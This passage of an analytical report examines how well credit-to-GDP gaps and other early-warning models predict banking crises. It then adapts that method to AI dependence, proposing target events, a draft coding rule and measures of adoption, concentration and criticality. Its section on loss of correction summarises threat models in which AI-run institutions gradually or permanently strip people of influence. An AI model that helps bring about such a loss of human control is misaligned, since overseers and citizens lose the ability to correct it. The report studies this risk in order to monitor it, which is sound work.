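| Hodrick-Prescott filter | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Bayesian model | 9 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Hamilton's method | 12 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Growth | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
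| Moving average | 10 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

Hamilton's method looks best when the researchers calibrate it on data that include the crisis, but it loses a third of its hits when they exclude those data. The moving average seems to improve without them only because its threshold drops from 8.7 to 1.7, which switches the signal on in 19 of the 21 countries.

Beltran and colleagues score each method by the average of its missed-crisis and false-alarm rates, giving the two errors equal weight. Lower is better, and signalling a crisis all the time would score 0.50. The Hodrick-Prescott filter scored 0.57, Hamilton's method 0.50 and the moving average 0.46. When the researchers also rewarded calibrations whose gaps changed little as new data arrived, the Hodrick-Prescott filter improved to 0.46. They describe most of the methods as performing reasonably well, which is generous,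 since even the best scored only slightly better than a constant signal.

The test is harsh in one respect, because it compares countries at the end of a worldwide credit boom. It measures whether the gap can predict where a crisis will occur, but not whether it avoids false alarms in calmer decades. An authority that saw 13 of 21 signals switched on would have learned, correctly, that credit was unusually high in much of the rich world. Some of the misses, such as Switzerland, also came from losses abroad, which domestic credit does not measure. But Beltran and colleagues got similar results when they excluded crises imported from abroad.

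### Emerging economies and crises without a credit boom

None of the emerging economies in the sample had a banking crisis in 2007–2008, so Beltran and colleagues could test the gap there only in-sample. Even on this easier test, the standard version caught fewer than half of the crises, and every method gave more false alarms than in advanced economies.

Shorter records do not seem to explain why the gap worked less well in emerging economies, which had 43 years of data on average, compared with 53 for advanced ones. When Beltran and colleagues cut the advanced economies' records to the same length, the gap still worked much better there. Differences in how often crises occurred do not seem to explain it either, since crises were about equally frequent in both groups. They suggest that emerging economies have other weaknesses that matter more, such as large deficits, debts in foreign currency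 or political instability. A country whose firms owe dollars can have a banking crisis after its currency falls, even if its total debt has grown at a normal pace.

Missing data make it hard to test these indicators on crises they were not fitted to. *Forecast-Augmented Credit-to-GDP Gap as an Early Warning Indicator of Banking Crises* (Geršl and Mitterling, 2021) lists 46 crises in emerging economies but uses only 17, because there are no credit figures for the years before the other 29. For advanced economies, it uses 30 of 33. Emerging economies also more often have healthy growth in first-time lending, which cannot be distinguished from a dangerous boom using the credit-to-GDP gap.

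Banks in rich countries can also fail without a credit boom, as American banks did in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had put its depositors' money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds. These lost value when interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The credit-to-GDP gap measures borrowing, so it cannot detect such losses at any threshold.

### Signals that later data erased

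An authority has to act on the credit-to-GDP gap as calculated at the time, which can differ a great deal from the gap calculated years later. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, measured this difference for the United States. They used 63 successive versions of the American credit and output statistics to calculate the gap an official would have seen in each quarter, then compared it with the gap based on all data up to the end of 2010.

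The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. For most of the trend methods tested, the early and late estimates had opposite signs 25 to 40 percent of the time, so credit that had seemed too high later seemed too low, or the reverse. Corrections to the statistics explained little of this. The revisions came mainly from changes at the end of the trend line. The trend for the latest quarter is estimated only from past data, and when later quarters arrive, the filter refits the line to data on both sides and moves it.

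Edge and Meisenzahl then supposed that supervisors would demand extra capital whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its values to date. Later data confirmed at most 40 percent of these signals, and for some methods almost none. Two of the unconfirmed signals came in the last quarter of 2001 and the second quarter of 2003. If supervisors had acted on the 2001 signal, American banks would have been short of between $2.1 billion and $58.8 billion of capital, depending on the size of the requirement and how much capital banks like to keep above it. Other research suggests that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of missing capital. At the top of the range, banks would have cut lending by about $109 billion just after a recession.

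Edge and Meisenzahl identify these false alarms by comparing the signals with the revised gap, not by checking whether a crisis followed. The revised trend is estimated from data that include the mortgage boom of 2003–2007, which raises the trend in the years around it. Credit in 2003 therefore looks more normal in retrospect partly because so much more lending followed. An official who acted on the 2003 signal would have been about four years early for the worst banking crisis since the 1930s, so acting on it would not have been an obvious mistake, but the 2001 signal is harder to defend.

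Geršl and Mitterling tried to correct possible bias in the early estimate by adding a five-year forecast to the end of each credit series before fitting the trend, using data from 56 countries. Some forecasts continued recent movements, some used the International Monetary Fund's projections, and others assumed that credit would stop growing or fall. None significantly improved the warnings for advanced economies. One difficulty is that a forecast made during a boom usually extends the boom, which raises the trend further and shrinks the gap. Assuming a fall in credit avoids this, and it somewhat improved the warnings for emerging economies, though the improvement was marginally significant.

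### How much the choice of filter matters

James Hamilton raises a more basic problem than revisions, arguing that the Hodrick-Prescott filter adds spurious movements to the data. If each change in a series is independent of the one before, the filter alone might make the gap rise and fall, and a signal based on that movement would be meaningless.

Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman of the BIS replied in 2018 with a paper recommending the filter, at least for credit gaps. According to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, they accept that the filter can create spurious movements and works poorly at the end of a series, but find that the proposed replacements have problems too. Their main argument, in Geršl and Mitterling's summary, is that no other gap they tried outperformed the one from the filter. Hamilton and a co-author answered in 2020 that the filter is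 inadequate even for credit.

The results for 2007–2008 do not settle the dispute. When Beltran and colleagues calibrated both methods on data up to 2004, both caught eight crises, and their false alarms differed only for New Zealand. But Hamilton's method was much more sensitive to the calibration period. Leaving out the later data moved its best threshold from 7.6 to 12, while the filter's moved only from 8.7 to 9.4.

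The dispute may also matter less than its tone suggests. Jylhä and Lof found that the standard gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the credit ratio over 16 quarters. An authority could therefore subtract the ratio of four years ago from today's and get almost the same indicator. Its past values would never change as new observations arrived, and policymakers could understand it without knowing about statistical filters.

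### Machine learning against a simple formula

A single indicator leaves out most of what economists know about an economy, so researchers have tried to predict crises from many variables at once. In *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) compared the logit model, an older statistical method, with four methods from machine learning. The logit model multiplies each indicator by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the indicators, and a random forest averages many such trees. The nearest-neighbor method finds the past quarters most similar to the present one, and a support vector machine draws a boundary between dangerous and quiet quarters.

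The data covered 22 crises in 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016 and ten indicators, including the credit-to-GDP gap, house prices, share prices, investment and the current account, which shows whether a country is borrowing from abroad. For each quarter from mid-2005, the researchers fitted the models using only what was known at the time and predicted whether a crisis would begin five to 12 quarters later. A forecast made in early 2006 could use few observations from after early 2003, because nobody yet knew whether a crisis would follow them.

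They scored the models by relative usefulness, which, when both mistakes matter equally, is

relative usefulness = 1 − share of pre-crisis quarters missed − false-alarm rate

A perfect model scores 1. A rule of always or never giving a signal scores 0.

| Model, with all ten indicators | In-sample | Out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.511 | 0.605 |
| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.126 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | −0.003 |
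| Nearest neighbors | 0.955 | −0.062 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | −0.186 |

The random forest was almost perfect in-sample but worthless out-of-sample, where the logit model went from last place to far ahead. Beutel and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the accidents of past crises as well as their causes. In their example, the true chance of a crisis is 80 percent in half of all quarters and 20 percent in the other half. Someone who knew these chances exactly would still miss a fifth of crises and give false alarms in a fifth of quiet quarters, for a usefulness of 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 on past data has therefore probably fitted random variation in that data.

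The logit model's 0.605 also calls for some caution, because a model does not normally do better on new data than on the data used to fit it. Most of the quiet quarters in the test must come from countries that escaped the crisis or from the years after it, when credit was weak in much of Europe and a model could easily be correct in giving no warning. On the same scale, the standard credit-to-GDP gap in the 21-country comparison scores −0.14. The difference is probably due partly to the ten indicators and partly to the easier test.

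Casabianca, Catalano and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning approach to rank the determinants of banking crises*, reached the opposite conclusion with a larger sample of 142 crises in 100 countries. They used AdaBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another and gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. They trained it on data from 1970–2005, tested it on 2006–2017, and found that it predicted crises better than a logit model. Its most important predictors were the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds and world economic growth. Both have the same value for every country in a given year, so much of what the model learned must be about when crises happen rather than where.

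Other studies disagree about whether machine learning does better, partly because they divide their data differently. Markus Holopainen and Peter Sarlin also found that it did, but Beutel and colleagues point out that more than 95 percent of the pre-crisis quarters in that study lay in the test period, which left the models almost no crises to learn from at the start. Studies that favor random forests have often relied on cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. When neighboring quarters and countries resemble each other, a model is in effect tested on data it was trained on.

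Machine learning may well predict better when the data include many crises. With only 20 or 30, a simple model whose variables economists can justify in advance is safer.

### One crisis counted many times

Even 20 or 30 overstates the number of separate crises. The crises of 2007–2008 make up 12 of the 19 in Aldasoro and colleagues' common sample, 14 of the 28 in advanced economies that Beltran and colleagues study, and 12 of the 21 in *Predicting vulnerabilities in the EU banking sector* (Behn, Detken and colleagues, 2016). These crises shared causes, chiefly losses on American mortgages and the freeze in lending between banks. An indicator that was high everywhere in 2006 is therefore credited with a dozen correct predictions of what was largely one event. If the 2007–2008 crises are counted as one, the three samples shrink to 8, 15 and 10.

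Behn and colleagues compared each country's own credit-to-GDP gap with a shared measure of how far credit in Europe, the United States, Japan and Canada together stood above its trend. The shared measure is the same for every country in a given quarter, so it cannot show which of them is in danger. Yet it caught 92 percent of pre-crisis quarters, against 81 percent for the national gaps, and had a lower false-alarm rate, 47 percent against 55 percent. They attribute part of this result to the many crises that began in 2008. Their other explanation, that danger spreads across borders, is also plausible, but a sample with one large wave of crises cannot separate the two.

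Almost all the out-of-sample evidence concerns the same wave of crises. Behn and colleagues instead tested a model on earlier ones. They left out a country that had suffered a crisis before 2007, fitted a model with several credit and price indicators to the other countries, and checked whether it would have given a warning in the omitted country. The warning signal first appeared 11 quarters before Finland's crisis of 1991, nine before Sweden's of 1990 and 11 before Italy's of 1994, and it was also present before Britain's of 1991. This is encouraging, because these crises had nothing to do with American mortgages. But the model used data from the 2008 crisis to predict crises in the 1990s, which no authority could have done at the time, and the researchers left out only countries that had a crisis, so the exercise provides little evidence about false alarms.

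### Were the false alarms really false?

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) defend the credit-to-GDP gap in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. They grant many of the objections but argue that some critics misread both the indicator's role and the aim of the capital requirement it guides. That requirement is meant to have banks build up capital while vulnerabilities grow. They find that the gap is a robust single indicator of growing vulnerabilities across many countries and crises.

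On this view, a signal that comes more than three years before a crisis can be right and still count as a false alarm. If American banks had raised extra capital in 2003 and kept it, it would have absorbed losses in 2008 just as well as capital raised in 2006. Behn and colleagues likewise say they want to predict vulnerable states from which a crisis could emerge, given a suitable trigger. But they still have to identify those states by the crises that followed, so a signal in a vulnerable country that avoided a crisis by luck counts as a false alarm in their data too.

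The evidence for the argument about timing is mixed. When Behn and colleagues tried to predict crises 13 to 20 quarters ahead instead of 7 to 12, their model became markedly less useful, and the effect of credit growth changed sign. Their model used many variables, so the result does not refute the claim for the gap alone, but it suggests that very early signals are less dependable than later ones.

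Early timing does not explain the false alarms before 2007 either, because Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Finland had no systemic banking crisis in the following decade. They may still have been vulnerable. Australia and New Zealand guaranteed their banks' borrowing in October 2008, and without those guarantees their two signals might now count as hits. Showing that a country was vulnerable would require evidence other than the gap, because if a high gap were proof enough, no outcome could count against the indicator. Such evidence could include an estimate of the losses the country's banks would have suffered if house prices had fallen.

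## What event should an AI-dependence indicator predict?

Ookla counted 51 disruption days for the leading AI services in the first quarter of 2026. An index of AI dependence that had stayed above its threshold throughout 2025 would have predicted all of them if its target event were a disruption day. But the same index would so far have given only false alarms if its target event were a breakdown of hospitals or payment systems caused by a loss of AI services, because no such breakdown is on record.

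Researchers need to decide which event an indicator should predict before they can sort its signals into correct ones and false alarms. Economists had to make this decision for banking crises and still disagree about parts of it.

### How economists date banking crises

Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, list 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. They look for two things: serious distress among banks, such as runs or heavy losses, and a significant response by the government. The crisis starts in the first year that has both. A response is significant if it includes at least three of these six measures:

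- freezing deposits or closing the banks for a time
- nationalizing important banks
- guaranteeing bank debts on a large scale
- spending at least 3 percent of GDP on restructuring banks
- lending banks at least 5 percent of their deposits and foreign liabilities
- buying assets worth at least 5 percent of GDP

Very severe losses are enough without these measures, for example if restructuring costs exceed 5 percent of GDP.

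Laeven and Valencia describe their numerical thresholds as based on judgment. Credit Suisse, which held 14.2 percent of Swiss banking assets, failed in March 2023. The Swiss National Bank provided 168 billion francs in emergency support, about a fifth of the country's annual output. The support equaled 4.5 percent of the banking system's liabilities, just below the 5 percent threshold, and the episode is not on their list. Lowering the threshold to 4 percent would not have been enough to include it, because Switzerland used at most one of the other measures, a state guarantee.

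Laeven and Valencia also think that the quick takeover of Credit Suisse avoided potentially significant damage to other banks. A warning for Switzerland would therefore count as a false alarm partly because the rescue worked. Warnings are meant to make authorities act, so the better authorities respond, the more often warnings will be counted as false alarms. A list of AI crises should have a separate category for crises that an emergency intervention averted.

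Finding cases also takes judgment. For the latest update, Laeven and Valencia searched International Monetary Fund reports for about 250 words and expressions that suggest banking stress, then examined the candidates by hand. They mark three of the 13 episodes they added as borderline (Nicaragua in 2018, Vietnam in 2022 and Sri Lanka in 2023). For the European Systemic Risk Board's own database, Lo Duca, Koban and colleagues combined a financial stress index with the judgment of national and European authorities. The database gives each crisis a start date and a date of return to normal. It also labels crises as domestic or imported, according to Open Risk Manual's *European Financial Crises Database*.

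Laeven and Valencia's definition does not exclude imported crises either. Researchers remove them later, when they test indicators of domestic credit. When Beltran and colleagues did so as a check, their sample shrank from 39 crises to 28. Removing these crises changes the target to suit the indicator. Most of the episodes that Laeven and Valencia added began outside the financial sector. Several followed the fall in oil prices in late 2014, which hurt banks in countries such as Angola and Chad. A measure of domestic borrowing has little chance of predicting an oil shock.

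A list of AI crises should include imported ones, meaning failures that began abroad. Most countries buy their leading AI services from foreign companies, so a list without these failures would omit most of the danger.

### Interruption

An interruption occurs when AI services stop and important functions fail as a result. The outage of September 3, 2026, did not meet this definition, because there are no reports that hospitals closed or payments failed.

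Interruption of an AI service is the possible target most like a banking crisis, because it has an onset date, can happen many times, and can affect several countries independently. Providers' logs record when a service stopped, but other data are needed to tell whether a function failed. These include the number of payments processed each hour, operations cancelled or benefit claims paid, along with the normal figures for that day of the week. For example, an outage would look the same in the provider's log for a hospital that still has its typists and one that has let them go, but the hospitals would differ in how many clinics they cancelled.

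Hospitals also cancel clinics because of strikes and snow, so someone has to establish the cause of each cancellation. The simplest solution is to require hospitals to report it, since their managers will usually know why they sent patients home.

### Common error

A common error occurs when many users of the same AI models make the same mistake at the same time. If an update to an AI scribe dropped some allergies from medical notes, 400 hospitals could start keeping faulty records on the same morning, while every service appeared to be working.

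Britain's Post Office had a comparable failure with ordinary accounting software. In 1999 it began to introduce Horizon, whose faults made money appear to be missing from branch accounts. Courts later convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in the branches. In December 2019 the High Court found that the software had contained errors that could cause such shortfalls.

The case has at least two possible onset dates, 20 years apart. If the event began when the faulty system came into use, a warning in 2005 came too late to prevent it. If it began when the High Court recognized the faults, the same warning was 14 years early. But with the later date, an indicator could score well by counting complaints about errors that had already happened. An authority that wants to prevent harm should use the first date, but it should also record the date of discovery, because the time between the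 two measures how long people failed to notice the faults.

Common errors can recur, since every new version of a model can introduce one. But they are harder to record than interruptions, because someone has to look for an error before it enters the statistics. If a hospital cuts the number of people checking AI-written notes from ten to two, it will probably find fewer errors and seem safer just as it becomes more dependent. Usable data would require people who do not rely on the same model to check a random sample of decisions each month, with the sample size held constant from year to year.

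### Loss of correction

A loss of correction occurs when people can no longer change what AI-run institutions do. Gradual disempowerment is the society-wide version, and it is the hardest target to define as an event.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may remain rich and well governed, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, write those laws and explain existing law. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a seemingly wealthy economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

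Absolute disempowerment would appear in ordinary statistics on food prices and living standards, and historians could give it a rough date. But by then people would already have lost the influence they needed to prevent it, perhaps decades earlier. Relative disempowerment has no obvious onset. A parliament might begin by using AI to summarize bills, then use it to draft amendments two years later and whole laws after five years. Each step has a date, but none is clearly the moment when members lost control, and each may have improved the laws.

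The process can also look like success. Kulveit and colleagues expect that relative disempowerment could bring fast growth, less crime and better public services. In a simplified model they present, wages rise early in automation and collapse later, before machines can do every task. An authority that used falling wages as its target event would first see years of rising wages. Credit booms also look healthy, but economists learned to distrust them because they eventually ended in visible losses.

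Kulveit and colleagues concede that the loss is hard to measure, partly because many of these systems have no external reference point. An auditor can check a medical note against the patient. To judge how far an economy or a state still serves people, the auditor would need an independent standard of what people want, but culture helps form those wants. Citizens who get all their news and advice from AI systems might truthfully say in a survey that they are satisfied.

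Finally, permanent disempowerment may happen only once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define it by two conditions: humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course, and it has no realistic way to regain it. They represent human influence as a number between 0 and 1 but stress that nobody has calibrated such a scale. The second condition is even harder to confirm. They point out that a civilization's failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that its collapse is permanent, and the same is true of lost influence. Economists can test the credit-to-GDP gap against a few dozen crises, but they could test an indicator of permanent disempowerment against one event at most, and people might then be unable to use the result.

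A smaller loss of control does fit the early-warning method. For example, a minister might change the rules for disability benefits on March 1, and on June 1 the agency's AI system might still be deciding claims by the old rules because no official knows how to change it. This loss has an onset date, ends when officials regain control and can happen in many agencies. Predicting such losses would be useful, but Kulveit and colleagues fear a permanent loss, and frequent small losses do not necessarily add up to one.

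### Would people let it happen?

The difficulty partly depends on the assumption that disempowerment would proceed smoothly. Jedlička (2026) disputes this in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers, although new technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters won attention for their demands about AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ. The "social singularity" of the title is an upheaval that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause before the technology arrives.

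If Jedlička is right, an indicator would be easier to test, because strikes, riots and emergency laws have dates. Countries that take different paths would also provide more cases to compare than a single worldwide decline would.

However, the criticism somewhat understates what Kulveit and colleagues say about resistance. They argue that competition would displace firms and officials who hold out, and that automated policing would make protest less effective. They also argue that citizens who turned to the state for protection from an AI-run economy would depend on it more just as it came to need them less. If some countries limited AI, they worry, the strongest economies would be those whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues are reasoning from incentives, not observations, but they do try to explain why resistance might fail.

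Jedlička draws on mixed examples, acknowledging that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. During that time, an authority would see the same data under either theory.

The critique makes a smooth, worldwide and permanent decline less likely, which affects how much weight to give the hypothesis, but it doesn't provide the missing onset date. The date of a protest can't fill that gap, because people may object long before or long after they lose influence. A country may also have no protests because its citizens are still in control or because protest has become pointless.

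### Measuring stress on a scale

An authority can measure stress continuously instead of drawing up a list of crises. Beltran and colleagues mention a study in which Peter Sarlin and Gregor von Schweinitz define a crisis as a period when an index of financial stress is above its 90th percentile. The index combines measures such as the extra interest that banks pay on short-term loans and swings in share prices and exchange rates. If a country has 80 quarters of data, the eight with the highest index values count as crisis quarters. Researchers can also drop the cutoff and try to predict the index itself, so that every quarter provides some evidence.

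The drawback is that a percentile threshold identifies crises in every country, because even a country that has never had a serious one has a worst tenth of its quarters. BSI Economics' *Timeline of episodes of systemic financial stress in Europe* describes a stricter method by Duprey and colleagues, who count an episode only if high market stress comes with lasting harm to the real economy. This condition separates crises from brief stock market falls. The distinction is important because recessions with high financial stress lasted six months longer on average and reduced output by three percentage points more than other recessions.

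A comparable measure of AI stress could contain:

- the hours for which essential organizations lost an AI service they normally use
- the resulting fall in what they delivered, such as payments, operations or decided claims
- the share of AI-made decisions that independent checkers found wrong, with extra weight for errors that several organizations had in common
- the time it took to correct an error everywhere after someone had found it

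The second item serves the same purpose as the condition about the real economy. Without it, the index would mostly follow the outage statistics. The index should leave out how many people use AI and how many employees can still work without it, because those belong in the early-warning indicator. If they were also part of the index, the indicator would be predicting its own inputs.

A continuous measure removes the need for an onset date, but it doesn't make the society-wide loss of correction a workable event to predict. There is still the problem of what to measure, and percentiles work badly for anything that moves steadily in one direction. If human influence fell a little every year from 2026, the worst tenth of the record would always be the most recent tenth. An analyst in 2036 would date the start of the crisis to 2035, and an analyst in 2046 would date it to 2044.

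### A draft coding rule

An authority could write a rule for interruption and common error much like Laeven and Valencia's. The version below applies to one country and a list of essential sectors fixed in advance: health care, payments, energy and water, transport, communications, and public administration including the courts.

| | Interruption | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Functions affected | Essential services deliver less than 75% of their normal volume because an AI service has stopped | At least 1% of a month's decisions or records in essential services are wrong because of a fault in a shared AI model |
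| Duration | At least 24 hours | At least 30 days in use |
| Number of sectors | Three, or one if more than half of its organizations are affected | Three, or one if more than half of its organizations are affected |
| Onset | First hour below 75% | First day the faulty version is in use, with the date of discovery recorded separately |
| End | Volume back to normal for a week | Fault removed and affected cases reviewed |

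The numbers in this rule are judgment calls, as they are in definitions of banking crises. The 24-hour minimum is probably too long for emergency care and too short for tax collection. Anyone who scores an indicator with this rule should also score it with, say, 12 and 48 hours, and distrust a result that changes much. The rule makes an exception for a single sector because a faulty AI scribe in most of a country's hospitals would be a crisis even if banks and railways ran normally.

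Events that meet two of the three criteria would count as borderline, and those that an emergency measure cut short would count as averted. If one provider's failure caused interruptions in 20 countries, the list should show 20 entries with a common cause. Otherwise, readers could mistake them for 20 independent tests, as happened with the banking crises of 2007–2008.

The outage of September 3 is not an event under this rule, if only because it lasted just a few hours. A fault like Horizon's in an AI model would be harder to classify. It would easily meet the minimum duration, but the faulty accounts were those of a single organization. The courts would count as a second sector only if the rule covers those who trusted a faulty system's results as well as its users. The authority should settle such questions before it calculates any indicator, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose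 the answer that gives the better score.

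## What can be measured about reliance on AI systems and their providers?

After deciding which events to predict, an authority needs measures that rise before them, as credit does before many banking crises. Statistical offices, central banks and AI developers already publish a good deal about how many people and firms use AI, less about which functions rely on it, and very little about how quickly users could replace a provider that failed.

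Financial authorities have gone furthest in trying to fill these gaps. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes what they collect and lists indicators they could use. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, usually by surveying firms. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often.

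The board distinguishes direct indicators, which measure the thing of interest, from proxy indicators, which authorities can use when direct data are missing. The table gives its main suggestions.

| Subject | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Adoption (direct) | Inventories of AI uses by activity and importance; share of firms using AI, by size |
| Adoption (proxy) | AI patents; AI-related jobs; spending on technology and research |
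| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical AI applications from outside providers |
| Concentration | Providers' market shares; number of critical services that rely on one provider or on closely connected ones |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of rival services; cost and time of switching; number of competitive providers |
| Automated decisions | Extent to which people take part in decisions made with AI |
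| AI-driven market correlations (proxy only) | Number of firms using each common AI model; statistical links between AI use and price movements; autonomy of AI systems in important markets |

The board concedes that it is hard to match indicators to particular vulnerabilities. Suppose, for example, that a bank has 30 AI tools from outside suppliers and 10 of its own. It drops 20 experimental outside tools and lets one of the remaining outside tools screen all its payments. The outside share of its tools falls from 75 to 50 percent, although the bank now depends far more on outside suppliers.

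### Adoption

The United States has the most frequent adoption figures, because the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent did between December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a working paper by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the share at just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

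The working paper also compares firms' expectations with what they did six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14 percent. Their expectations had become more accurate by the end of 2025, when just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, close to the share that did. Asking firms about their plans may therefore give an authority about six months' extra notice of rising adoption, which is useful but much less than the years of warning that credit data can give.

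The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on what a survey counts. In a town with nine one-person shops and a hospital with 91 staff, if only the hospital uses AI, 10 percent of employers use it but 91 percent of employees work for one that does. National figures differ for the same reason. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work. The employee-weighted share is a better guide to dependence than the unweighted share of firms, though a small company that processes payments may matter more than a large restaurant chain.

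The trend in firms' AI use is hard to read because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve 2026). About 9 percent of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old wording, and about 18 percent did at the end of the year under the new one. An indicator built like the credit-to-GDP gap would show this jump as a boom, although an unknown part of it came from the change in wording.

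British figures are more detailed but less frequent. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in a series the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority since 2019. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 percent used AI, compared with 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warn against comparing these figures directly because the respondents and the survey's scope changed. Four readings in seven years are also far too few to estimate a trend like the one used to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap.

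The European Central Bank study *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) also relies on a mix of surveys and evidence from banks and investment funds. EconoTimes reports that the study found higher AI adoption in northern countries than in southern and eastern ones. The EU-wide adoption rate of about 20 percent looks similar to the American rate, but according to the study, surveys with different definitions, populations and questions are not directly comparable.

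Proxies can be worse than infrequent surveys. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of patents, where AI's share of applications by the largest American banks grew for most of a decade and then leveled off over the last three years. AI use at British financial firms rose by 17 percentage points between 2022 and 2024. These figures cover different countries, but patents and use might diverge in any country, because a bank may patent AI it develops but has nothing to patent when it rents a finished model. Patents would then miss the banks that rely most on outside providers.

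Adoption rates, even when measured perfectly, can level off while dependence keeps growing. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). That share cannot rise much further, however dependent the banks become. A bank counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or an AI system approves every loan.

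### Criticality

Measures of criticality are meant to separate those two banks. The Financial Stability Board calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Authorities can ask firms to keep a register of such services, or look for them in banks' plans for surviving a crisis. Few authorities do so yet, and those that do mostly rely on the firms' own judgment.

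The British survey includes a measure of this kind, because firms classify their AI systems by importance. In 2026 outside providers supplied 39 percent of all the systems and 53 percent of the highly material ones, meaning those that matter most to the firm. In 2024 the figures were 33 and 35 percent. These shares make it possible to work out how much more likely an outside system was than an in-house one to be highly material:

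2024: (35 ÷ 33) ÷ (65 ÷ 67) ≈ 1.1

2026: (53 ÷ 39) ÷ (47 ÷ 61) ≈ 1.8

In 2024 an outside system was only slightly more likely than an in-house one to be highly material, but by 2026 it was about 1.8 times as likely. This change is a better indicator of dependence than the rise in adoption from 75 to 86 percent. Part of it could still come from different firms answering the survey, or from differences in how firms distinguish outside systems from in-house ones. The Financial Stability Board found that some firms classify an outside model they have modified as third-party, while others classify it as their own.

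Firms may also misjudge which systems are critical. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article about the British survey, reports that only 24 percent of firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, and that 81 percent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety.

A service can be critical for society without being critical for any single user. Suppose 50 insurers use the same AI model to sort claims. Each tells its supervisor that the service is not critical, because claims could wait a week. Then a flood damages 100,000 homes, the model fails, and none of the 50 can pay for emergency repairs. Adding up the insurers' answers would give zero critical services. To find this weakness, an authority has to ask what would happen if all users lost the service at once, which an individual insurer has little reason to consider.

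### Concentration among providers

The insurers' problem arose because they shared a provider. In the British survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 percent of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. In 2024, the top three providers' share was 73 percent for cloud services, 44 percent for models and 33 percent for data, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* and the Financial Stability Board. The share for models had been 18 percent in 2022. These percentages count relationships, so a bank trying out a chatbot may add as much to the total as one that runs its payments on the same provider's computers.

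Competition authorities often summarize market shares in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the providers' shares, written as fractions, then

concentration index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If three AI providers have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal providers. If the shares are shares of users, the index is also the chance that two users picked at random have the same provider. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same concentration, which here is about 2.6.

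Squaring the shares gives large providers more weight, which adding up the top three shares does not. For example, if the three leaders behind the British figure of 79 percent are equal in size and all other providers are tiny, the index is about 0.21, roughly what it would be in a market with nearly five equal providers. If one provider has almost all of the 79 percent, the index is about 0.62, which corresponds to fewer than two equal providers. Regulators would have to publish the individual shares for anyone to tell which case is closer to the truth.

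National shares can also hide local or sectoral monopolies. If all of a country's hospitals use one AI provider and all its banks use another, the national index could be tolerable even though either provider's failure would disable an entire sector. An authority should calculate the index separately for each essential service. It also needs the combined figures, because Weistroffer finds that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. For example, a faulty update to one model could distort credit scores at one bank and fraud checks at another.

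### Shared clouds and chips

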